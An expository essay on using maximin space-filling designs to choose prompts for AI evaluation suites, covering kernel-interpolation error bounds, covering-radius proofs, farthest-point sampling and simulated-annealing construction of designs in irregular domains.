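# Maximin space-filling designs for AI evaluation suites: when kernel-interpolation error bounds justify spreading test inputs evenly

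## Test suites as designed experiments

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of prompts that a tester gives an AI system to learn how it behaves. The tester grades each answer, often as pass or fail, and reports a score. Developers, governments and customers rely on these suites to judge large language models. Even a large suite contains only a tiny fraction of the prompts users will type, so its usefulness depends on how much the graded answers reveal about prompts outside it.

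Choosing where to measure is an old problem in statistics, known as experimental design. One solution is the maximin design, which places a fixed number of test points so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. Pronzato and Müller (2011), in *Design of computer experiments*, compare it to arranging restaurant tables so that diners are least likely to overhear the next party. Engineers use these designs to choose settings for slow computer simulations, and a theorem about prediction error supports the practice. An evaluator needs to know whether the same reasoning justifies spreading prompts evenly.

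The choice of prompts matters because each one costs money. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (public test suites), a little under two dollars a run. One pass through GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829 with a frontier model, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $8,000 for the agent's work and another $1,320 for a second model to grade it.

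Running each test input several times multiplies the cost of an evaluation. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) tested 20 models on 120 competition mathematics questions, 80 times each, which took 192,000 runs and 7,445 hours of GPU time. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a suite of computer-use tasks, ran each model only once. It followed an earlier suite, whose single runs it attributes partly to a cost of up to thousands of dollars per model.

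*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that evaluators can reduce the computation for cheap question-and-answer suites by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, whereas agent suites allow a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Agent suites also cost the most per test, so evaluators of agents have good reason to choose their tests carefully.

### Functions, designs and surrogates

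Let x be an input and let f, the response function, give the quantity that the evaluator measures at x, such as the probability that a model answers prompt x correctly. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats f as an unknown function from a model's inputs to a score. The domain is the set of all inputs the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, and the design is the finite set X = {x₁, …, x_N} of inputs at which the evaluator measures f.

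A surrogate is an easy-to-compute approximation of f, fitted to the measured values, that predicts f everywhere else. *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of Robert Gramacy's textbook on surrogates, describes a surrogate as a substitute for the real thing. Most people who run test suites never fit one, but a hospital that tries an assistant on forty questions about drug doses and concludes that the assistant will handle a forty-first is using a surrogate informally.

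To predict the value of f at an untried input from measured values, a surrogate needs an assumption about how strongly the values at any two inputs are related. A kernel is a function that specifies this assumption. In the usual kernels, the relation is strong for nearby inputs and weakens with distance.

A Gaussian process turns the kernel into a probability model in which, before any measurement, the values of f at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal with covariances given by the kernel. Each measurement then updates the predictions for all other inputs. Suppose an evaluator expects a success rate of 0.5 on each of two prompts, is equally unsure about both, and uses a kernel that gives the two values a correlation of 0.8. An exact measurement of 0.9 on one prompt moves the prediction for the other to 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.82 and cuts its standard deviation by 40%. With a correlation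 of 0.1, the prediction moves only to 0.54 and the standard deviation falls by half of one percent. A test reduces uncertainty substantially for nearby inputs and hardly at all for distant ones, which is the intuition behind leaving no part of the domain far from a test.

All of this requires a distance between inputs. For prompts, researchers usually get one from an embedding, a vector that a trained encoder computes from a text. Encoders tend to place texts with similar meanings near each other, so the distance between two vectors can serve as the distance between two prompts. In one version of their method, Huang and colleagues embed each prompt with an off-the-shelf OpenAI encoder and define the kernel of a Gaussian process on the resulting vectors.

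### From simulators to language models

The method comes from computer experiments, in which the object under test is a program, such as a simulation of airflow or an engine. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) gave the field its standard description. The output is deterministic, so running the code twice on the same inputs gives the same result. Runs often require a lot of computation, and a common aim is to fit a predictor that requires less. A companion paper, *Designs for Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Schiller and Welch, 1989), stated the design problem as choosing inputs that allow efficient prediction at untried ones. *A Bayesian Approach to the Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Currin, Mitchell and colleagues) used a Gaussian process to express uncertainty about the code's output.

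In 2011, Pronzato and Müller described evenly spread designs as standard practice, but they called the belief that such designs give better predictions "statistical folklore" and reviewed when it holds. Auffray, Barbillon and Marin (2018), in *Maximin design on non hypercube domain and kernel interpolation*, gave a theoretical justification for maximin designs in particular. Their inputs are lists of d real numbers from a bounded region, which may be irregularly shaped, and their example is a computer code that models the behaviour of an aircraft engine. Their surrogate is the kernel interpolant, the smoothest function that passes through every measured value, with smoothness measured by the kernel's norm. It makes the same predictions as kriging, the geostatisticians' name for Gaussian-process prediction.

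A language model is like a resource-intensive simulator in that nobody can write down f and every evaluation uses resources, but the two differ in other ways.

A language model's input is text. An engineer can set an angle to any value between 2.0 and 2.1 degrees, but there is no sentence halfway between two sentences. An embedding assigns every text a position in a continuous space, but not every position has a corresponding text. An evaluator who computes an ideal location for the next test may find no prompt there and have to use the closest one available. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) similarly generate points in a continuous space and replace each with the nearest tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), so whole regions of the space map to a single prompt.

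The answers are also sampled. A language model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and the same prompt can produce a right answer on one occasion and a wrong one on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i,

where x_i is the mean score on that question and ε_i is random with mean zero. Miller's x_i is what f(x) denotes here: the average over all the answers the model might give to that prompt. When the whole answer is a single token, the evaluator can read this average directly from the model's token probabilities. For anything longer the evaluator has to estimate it, by asking more than once.

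Setting a model's temperature to zero to remove randomness is an imperfect remedy. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, found that commercial services return varying outputs even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its most probable token. *GYROval* (2026) reports that in the lab's own test, 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature zero gave 80 different completions. All 1,000 were identical once the lab used software whose results did not depend on which other requests the machine was processing. Miller's more basic objection is that changing the temperature changes what is being measured. On a true-or-false question that a model gets right 60% of the time, temperature zero changes f(x) from 0.6 to 1.

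Finally, many scores are pass or fail, whereas a simulator returns a temperature or a pressure to several decimal places. A single graded answer is scored 0 or 1 even where f(x) is 0.5, so a surrogate that passes exactly through such values would reproduce their random noise. The deterministic theory therefore needs an extension before it applies, but none of this rules out surrogates. Gramacy points out that biologists and economists now fit them to epidemic and market simulations that are random by design.

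### Three goals for a suite

The right place to put tests depends on what the evaluator wants to learn, and evaluators want at least three things.

Most test suites are used to estimate an average score. If f(x) is the model's score on prompt x and p(x) is the frequency of that prompt in some population of interest, the target is the integral of f(x)p(x) over the domain. Miller treats the questions in a suite as a random draw from such a population. With N independent pass-or-fail questions and an observed score of s̄, the standard error is √(s̄(1 − s̄)/N), so a model that passes 80 of 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. This formula doesn't use the distances between prompts or require f to be smooth.

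NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes average accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from average accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions. Research on shortening benchmarks mostly concerns the first. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, survey 119 papers and define the task as choosing a subset that is cheaper to run and recovers the full benchmark's score or ranking to within a tolerance ε. A subset can meet this definition without correctly predicting the result on any single untried prompt, and meeting it gives no assurance about prompts outside the benchmark.

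A second goal is to predict behaviour prompt by prompt, which means learning the function f itself. According to NIST, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about simple tables and the other on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from one question to the next. Someone who wants to predict success on a particular question therefore needs more than the average.

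*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) traces work on "assessors", models trained on a system's past results to predict its performance on individual new items. It also cites a finding that people did only marginally better than chance at predicting where GPT-4 would succeed. *PredictaBoard* (2025) calls for such predictions to be made before the model sees the item, and for benchmarks to rate models on predictability as well as performance. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's account of the General Scales work, says the motive is that ordinary benchmarks do not reliably predict outcomes on new tasks.

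The remaining goal is to find failures. If f measures the severity of an error, the target is the set of inputs where f(x) exceeds some threshold λ. Huang and colleagues treat finding this set as a separate objective from estimating the average, and they use a different rule to choose the next prompt. A search for failures concentrates on areas where failures seem likely. Eshra and colleagues point out that such a search shows where and how a model fails but does not estimate how probable failure is.

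The aims of estimating average performance and finding failures can conflict sharply. Suppose a model fails badly on one prompt in a thousand and on no others. A suite that misses every failure gets the average wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point, which few people would mind, but it is useless to an evaluator who is looking for failures. A suite of 200 randomly drawn prompts will miss every failure about 82% of the time.

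The theory of computer experiments mostly addresses the second goal. Pronzato and Müller say they consider only the objective of reproducing a code's behaviour over a given domain. An evaluator who wants an average or a list of failures is using an argument made for another purpose.

### The argument for even spreading

Carried over to prompts, the case for a maximin suite rests on six premises.

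1. A maximin design leaves no large gap. When the tests are as far apart as possible, no input in the domain lies far from all of them.
2. The error of the surrogate shrinks with the largest gap. For suitable kernels, there is an upper limit on the error at every untried input, and that limit falls as the gaps close.
3. The response function is smooth by the standard of a known kernel. The limit is proportional to a measure of how rough f is, and the evaluator has to know which kernel to judge it by.
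4. N is large enough to make the gaps small. Auffray and colleagues observed that kriging works well with fewer than ten input variables, whereas a typical text embedding has hundreds or thousands of coordinates.
5. Distance between prompts tracks difference in behaviour. Ling and colleagues warn that items that look diverse in an embedding may still test similar abilities.
6. The largest error is what matters. The limit applies to the worst-predicted input in the domain, and a prompt that users type every day counts for no more than one that nobody will ever type.

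The method is appealing because, if all six hold, an evaluator can choose prompts by distance alone, before seeing any answers, and still have a guarantee about every prompt in the domain.

The first two premises are mathematical statements, which a proof can settle. The third and fourth concern the system under test and the size of the budget, and an engineer with a simulator has to worry about them too. The fifth is harder to justify for language models, because an engineer's inputs are physical quantities with a known bearing on the output, while the distance between two prompts depends on the evaluator's choice of encoder. The sixth assumes a particular purpose, and no experiment can establish it for an evaluator who has a different one.

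The premises also fail in different ways. If the fourth is false, the guarantee remains true but is useless. For example, guaranteeing that a predicted probability is off by no more than 3 is uninformative, since no probability can be off by more than 1. If the fifth is false, a suite can cover the embedding space evenly and still test one ability over and over. Even if a premise is false, evenly spread suites might still beat random ones for reasons unrelated to the theorem, and only a direct comparison could show whether they do. Each premise therefore needs its own test, starting with the first, which is a matter of geometry.

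## Separation, covering and what a maximin design guarantees

The first premise says that tests placed as far apart as possible leave no large gap. It links two different distances. The separation distance δ of a design is the distance between its two closest points:

δ = min ‖x_i − x_j‖, over all pairs i ≠ j.

The covering radius h describes the untested inputs. It is the largest distance from any input to its nearest test:

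h = max_y min_i ‖y − x_i‖, where y ranges over the whole domain.

If h = 0.2, every input is within 0.2 of a test input. We assume throughout that the domain is closed and bounded, so these extremes exist.

A maximin design maximizes δ, and a minimax design minimizes h. Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker proposed both for computer experiments in 1990. Pronzato and Müller extend their restaurant comparison to the minimax design, which arranges the tables so that a waiter is always close to one.

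A minimax design seems the natural choice because the premise is about h, but h is hard to compute. Computing δ for 100 tests takes 4,950 distances, whereas computing h requires searching the entire domain for the input farthest from its nearest test. *Minimax and maximin space-filling designs* (Pronzato, 2017) gives this as the reason people often settle for a maximin design. This is safe only if a large δ also limits h.

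### Why a maximin design leaves no large gap

Auffray and colleagues proved that a maximin design satisfies h ≤ δ. In their proof, they suppose some input x₀ lies farther than δ from every test. Take two tests exactly δ apart and move one of them to x₀. The moved test is now more than δ from all the others, and the distances among the others have not changed. The new design therefore has a separation of at least δ and fewer pairs at distance δ than the old one.

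If that was the only closest pair, the separation has grown, so the original design was not maximin. If other pairs were also δ apart, the separation is still δ and the two designs tie. The definition of a maximin design therefore breaks ties between designs with the same δ in favor of the one with fewer pairs at that distance. With this rule the move always improves the design, so x₀ cannot exist.

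The tie-break can change how well a design covers the pool. Suppose a pool contains five prompts, at positions 0, 1, 10, 11 and 20 on a line, and the evaluator can run only four tests. Any four of the prompts include both 0 and 1 or both 10 and 11, so no design has a separation above 1. The design {0, 1, 10, 11} reaches that maximum but leaves the prompt at 20 a distance of 9 from the nearest test. The design {0, 1, 10, 20} also reaches it and leaves no prompt more than 1 from a test. The tie-break prefers this second design because it has one closest pair, while the first has two.

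The inequality also bounds how far a maximin design can fall short of the best coverage. Let h* be the smallest covering radius that N tests can achieve, which a minimax design attains. Adding the input farthest from a maximin design's tests gives N + 1 points, and because h ≤ δ, no two of them are closer than h. The N balls of radius h* around the minimax tests cover the domain, so one ball must contain two of these points, which are then at most 2h* apart. Hence h ≤ 2h*, and a maximin design's covering radius can be up to twice the smallest possible. Pronzato credits the pigeonhole step to Gonzalez's 1985 work on clustering.

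### How tight the guarantee is

For any design with at least two tests on a connected domain, which is one that does not fall into separate pieces, h is at least δ/2. The distance from an input y to x₁, minus its distance to the nearest other test, varies continuously with y. This difference is negative at x₁ and positive at every other test, so it must be zero at some input because the domain is connected. At that input, x₁ and some other test x_j are both at distance r and no test is nearer, so h ≥ r. Since x₁ and x_j are at least δ apart and at most 2r apart, r ≥ δ/2, and therefore h ≥ δ/2.

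The mesh ratio is h divided by δ/2. If balls grow at the same rate around every test, they first touch at radius δ/2 and first cover the domain at radius h. The two inequalities imply that a maximin design on a connected domain has a mesh ratio between 1 and 2.

Both ends of this range occur with only two tests. On the interval [0, 1], the maximin design is {0, 1}, so δ = 1. The midpoint is the input farthest from its nearest test, so h = 1/2 and the mesh ratio is 1. The minimax design is {1/4, 3/4}, with h = 1/4. Its mesh ratio is also 1, so a low mesh ratio does not guarantee the smallest possible h. The maximin design has a larger h because half of the region within distance h of each test lies outside the interval. This difference shrinks as the number of tests N grows. At the positions that Pronzato and Müller give, h is 1/(2(N − 1)) for the maximin design and 1/(2N) for the minimax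 design, a difference of about 1% when N = 100.

On an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the maximin design for two tests puts them at two corners. The third corner is at distance 1 from both, so h = δ = 1 and the mesh ratio is 2. Placing one test at the midpoint of a side and the other near the opposite corner reduces h to 1/2. With three tests, the maximin design puts one at each corner. The input farthest from any test is then the centre, at a distance of 0.58, and the mesh ratio drops to 1.15.

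In both examples, the maximin design places its tests on the boundary. Pronzato notes that maximin designs do this much more than minimax designs, and that the difference grows with the number of dimensions. In a collection of prompts, the boundary is made up of the most unusual prompts, so a maximin suite will tend to contain more unusual prompts than users would type.

### Latin hypercubes, Sobol' points and random tests

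Engineers also use designs that are evenly spread in other senses, such as the Latin hypercube, which divides the range of each input variable into N levels and uses every level exactly once. This helps when some variables turn out not to matter, because the tests still try N different values of the ones that do. Pronzato and Müller warn that maximin and minimax designs can be poor in this respect. But a Latin hypercube can leave large gaps. For example, N equally spaced points along a diagonal of the unit square form a Latin hypercube that leaves two corners empty. The usual remedy is to search for the Latin hypercube with the largest separation.

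That remedy fails on a triangle. Auffray and colleagues consider the half of the unit square where the horizontal coordinate u is at least as large as the vertical coordinate v. The test with the lowest u must also have the lowest v. The test with the next-lowest u must then have the next-lowest v, because the first test has already used the lowest, and so on. Every test ends up on the line u = v. The corner at (1, 0) is 0.71 from that line, so h never falls below 0.71, however many tests the engineer runs.

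Sobol' and Halton sequences generate points one after another so that the share of points in any axis-aligned box is close to the box's share of the volume. This property, called low discrepancy, makes the sequences good for estimating averages. They also cover the unit cube well, with a covering radius that shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d) in d dimensions, the fastest possible rate. Their weakness is separation. Suzuki (2025), in *Exact $\ell^\infty$-separation radius of Sobol' sequences in dimension 2*, derived a formula for the distance between the closest pair. Among the first 256 Sobol' points in the unit square, two differ by no more than 1/256 in either coordinate, whereas neighbours in a 16-by-16 grid are 1/15 apart.

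Designs are quasi-uniform if their mesh ratio stays below a fixed limit as N grows. Sobol' points in the plane are not quasi-uniform, since Suzuki shows that their mesh ratio grows at least in proportion to N^(1/4). Goda, Hofer and Suzuki (2025) proved in *Disproving the quasi-uniformity of the Halton sequences and of some Halton-type sequences* that Halton sequences are not quasi-uniform in any dimension above one. Dick, Goda and colleagues (2026) report in *On the quasi-uniformity properties of quasi-Monte Carlo point sets and sequences* that the question was still open in February 2026 for Sobol' sequences in three or more dimensions. None of this is a serious problem for the first premise, because near-duplicate tests do not create gaps in coverage, although they waste part of the budget and can make kernel interpolation numerically unstable.

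A quasi-uniform design can also be lopsided. Dick and colleagues describe designs on [0, 1] that place about two-thirds of the tests in the right half, even though their mesh ratio stays bounded as N grows. An unweighted average of the scores would therefore give that half about two-thirds of the total weight.

Independent random tests leave gaps and near-duplicates. If we divide a domain into 100 cells of equal volume and draw 100 tests uniformly at random, each cell has a 37% chance of remaining empty, so about 37 cells receive no test while others receive several. Reaching every cell takes about 519 random tests on average.

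### Choosing tests from a pool of prompts

An evaluator usually selects tests from a finite pool of existing prompts, so the domain is the pool itself. The proof that h ≤ δ still works because it doesn't assume a continuous space. It also doesn't need the triangle inequality, since it compares distances without adding them. The guarantee therefore holds even when the evaluator measures dissimilarity as one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which can violate that inequality. The comparison with the best possible coverage, h ≤ 2h*, does require the triangle inequality.

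The lower limit on h fails for a finite pool, because the pool is not connected. Suppose four prompts lie at 0, 0.1, 10 and 10.1 on a line. The maximin pair is {0, 10.1}, with δ = 10.1, but every prompt is within 0.1 of a test, so the mesh ratio is 0.02. This failure helps the evaluator, because coverage of a pool of tight clusters can be far better than one would expect from δ. The evaluator can also compute h easily for a finite pool, since it requires only the distance from each prompt to each test.

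Good coverage of the pool does not guarantee good coverage of what users will type. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky (2021), in *Quasi-uniform designs with optimal and near-optimal uniformity constant*, show that the covering radius over a wider domain can be as large as the covering radius over the pool plus the largest distance from that domain to the pool. If an evaluator measures that every prompt in the pool is within 0.3 of a test, but can only guess that every possible user prompt is within 0.5 of the pool, then even if the guess is right, a user prompt could be 0.8 from the nearest test.

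Finding an exact maximin design in a large pool is difficult, but a greedy method gives the same bound. Farthest-point sampling, also called greedy k-center, starts with any prompt and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. The distance from each new prompt to the nearest earlier one equals the covering radius just before it is added. Adding tests never increases the covering radius, so these distances never grow. After N steps, δ is therefore the last of these distances, which is the covering radius of the first N − 1 tests. Adding the final test cannot increase that radius, so h ≤ δ without any tie-break. On the five-prompt pool above, the method starts at 0, adds 20 and then 10, and finishes with either 1 or 11, so it never produces the bad design.

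Pronzato and Zhigljavsky show that for every N, farthest-point sampling keeps the covering radius h within twice its smallest possible value and the separation distance δ above half its largest possible value. An evaluator who uses it loses little worst-case coverage compared with an exact maximin design.

An evaluator can also fix a distance r instead of the number of tests, then go through the pool and keep each prompt that is farther than r from every prompt kept so far. Every rejected prompt is within r of a kept one, so the kept prompts cover the pool within r. Many people remove near-duplicates from a dataset this way, and they get the same covering guarantee even if coverage wasn't their goal. The drawback is that the evaluator doesn't know the size of the suite in advance. It cannot exceed the number of balls of radius r/2 needed to cover the pool, because kept prompts are more than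 r apart and so no two can lie in the same ball.

### Suites that grow

Evaluators often want to extend a suite without discarding the results they already have. Farthest-point sampling works for this because each design contains the previous one and the mesh ratio is at most 2 at every size. In a continuous domain, no method that adds tests one at a time can keep the ratio at or below a constant smaller than 2 forever. Pronzato and Zhigljavsky prove this by contradiction. If the mesh ratio eventually stayed at or below some b < 2, then h ≤ bδ/2. Each new test lies within h of an existing one, so each addition would multiply the separation δ by at most b/2, and δ would shrink exponentially. But N balls of radius h must cover the domain, so h cannot shrink faster than N^(−1/d). With a bounded mesh ratio, neither can δ, which contradicts the exponential decrease.

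This limit does not apply to a suite of fixed size. Xu and Goda (2025) point out in *Constructive quasi-uniform sequences over triangles* that, in the plane, a lattice of equilateral triangles has a mesh ratio of about 1.15 and a square lattice about 1.41. An evaluator who knows the final budget can therefore hope for a somewhat more even suite than one who adds tests as money arrives.

The mesh ratio is only an indirect measure of coverage. On the unit square, Pronzato and Zhigljavsky chose 80 points by farthest-point sampling, starting at the centre, and got h = 0.125. A variant that avoids the boundary reduced h to 0.091, although its guaranteed upper bound on the mesh ratio is weaker, at about 2.7.

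In a continuous domain, the hard step is finding the input farthest from the existing tests. Xu and Goda solved this for arbitrary triangles by showing that this input must be a corner, a point on an edge whose two nearest tests are equally far away, or an interior point whose three nearest tests are equally far away. Their method checks these candidates at each step. It brings the mesh ratio down to 2 or less after finitely many steps, but the ratio can start much higher. On a thin triangle with sides 1, 1 and 0.1, tests at the three corners have a mesh ratio of about 10, because two of them are only 0.1 apart.

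Yang and Goda (2026), in *Exact construction of quasi-uniform designs over polytopal domains*, extended the approach to any finite union of polytopes (flat-sided shapes such as polygons and polyhedra), including unions with notches or separate pieces. The mesh ratio is at most 2 from the second test onwards. The algorithm uses exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot change which point it selects.

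Yang and Goda also report a result by Goda and Xu about selecting points from random candidates, which is closer to what an evaluator with a pool of prompts does. The number of candidates has to grow in proportion to N log N for the N selected points to have a bounded mesh ratio with high probability, so a random pool that is always ten times the size of the suite will eventually be too small.

The exact algorithms require a list of linear inequalities that describes the domain. An engineer who can only check whether a given point lies in the domain needs a different method.

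## Finding a maximin design by simulated annealing in an irregular domain

Engineers often cannot describe in advance the region where a simulator works. Auffray and colleagues faced this problem with their aircraft-engine code, which fails for some combinations of flight conditions. Their method therefore requires only a known bounded region that contains the domain and a quick way to check whether any given point is in the domain. An evaluator is in a similar position if a filter decides which texts count as, for example, medical questions.

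Rejection sampling draws random points from the domain using only a membership check. The engineer generates points throughout the surrounding region and discards those outside the domain. If the domain fills little of that region, the engineer discards most of the points. In an example from *Constrained Minimum Energy Designs* (Huang, Joseph and Ray, 2021), the domain fills 0.53% of the unit square, and only 14 of 2,385 generated points fall inside it.

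Turning random points into a maximin design is harder. The separation δ depends only on the closest pair, so moving any other test either leaves δ unchanged or lowers it. A search that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck, because a test surrounded by others may have to pass close to one of them to reach a gap. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse design, and does so less often as a parameter called the temperature falls. Kincaid and Ninh (2023), in *Simulated Annealing*, trace the method to a 1953 paper in statistical mechanics, which researchers adapted to hard combinatorial problems in the 1980s.

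### One iteration, step by step

Auffray and colleagues define the energy of a design as U(X) = D − δ, where D is the largest distance between any two points of the domain, so lower energy means larger separation. Their Algorithm 1 first draws many random points from the domain and computes their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the domain extends in each direction. It randomly picks N of these points as the first design, then repeats four steps.

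1. Draw a pair of tests with probability proportional to 1/(‖x_i − x_j‖ + γ), where γ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
2. Choose one of the two tests by a fair coin flip.
3. Propose a new position for it from a Gaussian distribution centred on its current position, with covariance τΣ, restricted to the domain. The parameter τ sets the typical size of a step.
4. Accept the new design X′ with probability min{1, exp(β(δ′ − δ)) · q(X′→X)/q(X→X′)}, and otherwise keep X. Here δ′ is the separation of X′, β is the inverse of the temperature, and q(X→X′) is the probability density of proposing X′ from X.

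The first step is more likely to pick pairs of tests that are too close together. With three tests at 0, 0.1 and 1 on a line, the algorithm draws the close pair 83% of the time. In a large design, it draws any given close pair much less often. Among 100 tests in a triangle with sides 1, 1 and 1.41, the chance of drawing a pair 0.08 apart is less than 0.4%, because there are 4,949 other pairs. Many iterations therefore move tests that don't affect δ.

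The exponential in the fourth step is the temperature rule. If a move would reduce the separation from 0.08 to 0.07, this factor is 0.37 when β = 100 but only 0.00005 when β = 1,000.

The ratio of densities corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than in the other. A test that has just moved away from its neighbours is less likely to be drawn again, so the return move is less likely. The boundary also makes proposals asymmetric, because half of a Gaussian centred on a straight edge lies outside the domain. Restricting the Gaussian to the domain doubles its density inside, so a given step from the edge into the interior is twice as likely as its reverse. With the correction, a long run at fixed β visits designs with density proportional to exp(−βU(X)). As β grows, this density concentrates on the designs with the largest separation.

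### When the boundary is unknown

To compute the ratio, the engineer needs the share of each Gaussian that lies inside the domain. That share is an integral over the domain, and a membership check alone does not give its exact value. Auffray and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this.

Algorithm 2 removes the restriction on the Gaussian. If the proposed position lies outside the domain, the algorithm keeps the current design and goes on to the next iteration. The ratio then depends only on distances between tests, which are easy to compute. However, this method wastes proposals, especially in many dimensions. For example, from a corner of an eight-dimensional cube, only about one small step in 256 stays inside.

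Algorithm 3 keeps the restricted Gaussian and drops the ratio, so it accepts a move with probability min{1, exp(β(δ′ − δ))}. The engineer can sample the restricted Gaussian by redrawing until a point passes the membership check. But without the ratio, the long-run density at fixed β is no longer proportional to exp(−βU(X)), and the convergence proof for Algorithm 1 does not apply.

Auffray and colleagues compared all three algorithms on cubes, where the integral is computable. They placed 100 tests in two dimensions, 250 in five and 400 in eight, and ran each algorithm 100 times, with a million iterations per run. Algorithms 1 and 3 achieved the largest separations. Algorithm 2 achieved smaller ones because it wasted proposals. Omitting the ratio did no visible harm in these cases.

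### What the convergence results guarantee

For Algorithms 1 and 2, Auffray and colleagues proved convergence in probability. Choose any tolerance ε. As the number of iterations n grows, the probability that the current design's separation is within ε of the maximum tends to 1. The theorem requires τ to stay between two positive limits and the inverse temperature to follow

β_n = log(n + e)/C, with C > N · R,

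where e is the base of natural logarithms and R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible separations. The proof uses the fact that N moves are enough to relocate every test, so the algorithm can get from any design to the neighbourhood of any other. Slow cooling keeps the probability of such a sequence from vanishing too quickly.

Auffray and colleagues proved that Algorithm 3, again under logarithmic cooling, first reaches a design within ε of the maximum in a finite expected number of iterations. This is useful because the program saves the best design it has found, even if the search later moves away from it. But the guarantee is weak because, as they point out, any algorithm that explores the space of designs well has a similar one, even at constant temperature. Repeatedly drawing N fresh random tests would also reach a near-optimal design in finite expected time, although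 that time could be very long.

None of these results gives a speed. Auffray and colleagues write that U is not regular enough for them to estimate one.

The schedule in the theorem is also far too slow to use. In the triangle with 100 tests, the largest separation found was 0.081, so C has to exceed 8.1. After a million iterations, β would be only 1.7, and the exponential factor for a move that cut the separation by 0.01 would be 0.98. Reaching β = 100 would take more than 10^350 iterations.

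In practice, they used β_n = log(n)/T₀, with T₀ set to a fraction of the median separation of random designs. Even if T₀ were as high as 0.0048, the mean separation of random designs in the triangle, β would be nearly 1,700 times the theorem's limit. They also tried β_n = √n/T₀, which cools even faster, and found it less sensitive to a poor choice of T₀. The theorem covers neither schedule, so the support for using them is experimental.

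### The triangle experiment

Auffray and colleagues ran the main test of how well annealing separates points in a domain that is not a cube. They compared four ways to place about 100 points in the half of the unit square below its diagonal, and repeated the three random methods 100 times. For the Latin hypercube, they optimized a 200-point design on the whole square and kept the 93 to 107 points that fell in the triangle.

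| Method | Mean δ | Smallest δ | Largest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 3 | 0.080 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Truncated maximin Latin hypercube | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Sobol' points in the triangle | 0.011 | – | – |
| Uniform random points | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

Annealing achieved more than twice the separation of the Latin hypercube, and its worst run was better than the best run of either other random method. Its results also varied little between runs, so an engineer could rely on a single one.

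The annealed designs reach at least 87% of the maximum possible separation. In any design with separation δ, the disks of radius δ/2 around the tests do not overlap, and they all fit inside the triangle widened by δ/2 on every side. The total area of the disks therefore cannot exceed the area of the widened triangle, so no design of 100 tests can have a separation above 0.092.

The comparison is still biased toward annealing, because Algorithm 3 maximizes separation and Sobol' points are designed for another purpose. It also omits square grids. A square grid with spacing 1/13 puts 105 points in the triangle, counting its edges, and any 100 of them have a separation of at least 0.077. Annealing improves on that by about 4%. It is more useful in domains where nobody knows the boundary, or where the number of dimensions makes a grid too large.

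### Checking an annealed design for gaps

An annealed design is only nearly maximin, so it may not satisfy h ≤ δ, which holds for every maximin design. Even a perfect search could still return a design with poor coverage, because the energy U depends on δ and not on the number of closest pairs. In the earlier pool of five prompts, the design that leaves one prompt far from every test has the same energy as the design that covers the pool well.

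The engineer can fix this by searching the domain for a point farther than δ from every test in the design. If no such point exists, h ≤ δ holds whether or not the design is maximin. Otherwise, the engineer moves one test of a closest pair to that point, as in the proof for maximin designs, and searches again. In a finite pool this process must end, because there are finitely many designs and each move produces a better one.

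In a continuous domain, it is hard to find the point farthest from its nearest test. *A repulsion-based method for the definition and the enrichment of optimized space* (Perrin and Cannamela, 2017) estimates the covering radius by drawing random points, 100,000 in one set of experiments, and taking the largest distance from any of them to its nearest test. This estimate never exceeds the true h, so it can reveal a gap but cannot rule one out. A gap that fills one ten-thousandth of the domain would almost certainly contain at least one of 100,000 random points. But in an eight-dimensional unit cube, a ball of radius 0.1 fills only four parts in a hundred million, and the same sample would miss it more than 99% of the time.

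Starting from the most isolated random points and moving each one away from its nearest tests would find more gaps for the same effort. Being certain of finding every gap requires knowing more about the domain, such as the linear inequalities that Yang and Goda's exact method uses.

### Other methods for constrained domains

If the engineer can write the constraints as formulas, nonlinear programming is an alternative. The solver maximizes δ subject to one constraint for each pair of tests and to the constraints that define the domain. Stinstra and colleagues used this approach in 2003. In *Non-collapsing Space-filling Designs for Bounded Non-rectangular Regions*, Draguljić, Santner and Dean compared it with their own method, which builds a design one input variable at a time. Their method chooses values for the first variable from a grid, adds values for the second, and discards partial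 combinations that can no longer satisfy the constraints. It also prevents any two tests from sharing a value of any variable. It is designed for bounded convex regions, which have no notches or holes.

For 50 tests on a quarter of a disk of radius 1, nonlinear programming achieved a larger separation than the column-wise method (0.140 against 0.120). With 100 tests, the full problem had too many constraints for the software that Stinstra and colleagues used. A variant that improves part of the design at a time reached only 0.049, while the column-wise method reached 0.079. Both results are poor for such a simple region, since a square grid with spacing 1/11 fits 106 points in it with a separation of 0.091. The column-wise method can't produce this grid because it doesn't let tests share coordinate values. It is also slow in many dimensions, taking almost six hours on average for 200 tests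 in ten dimensions.

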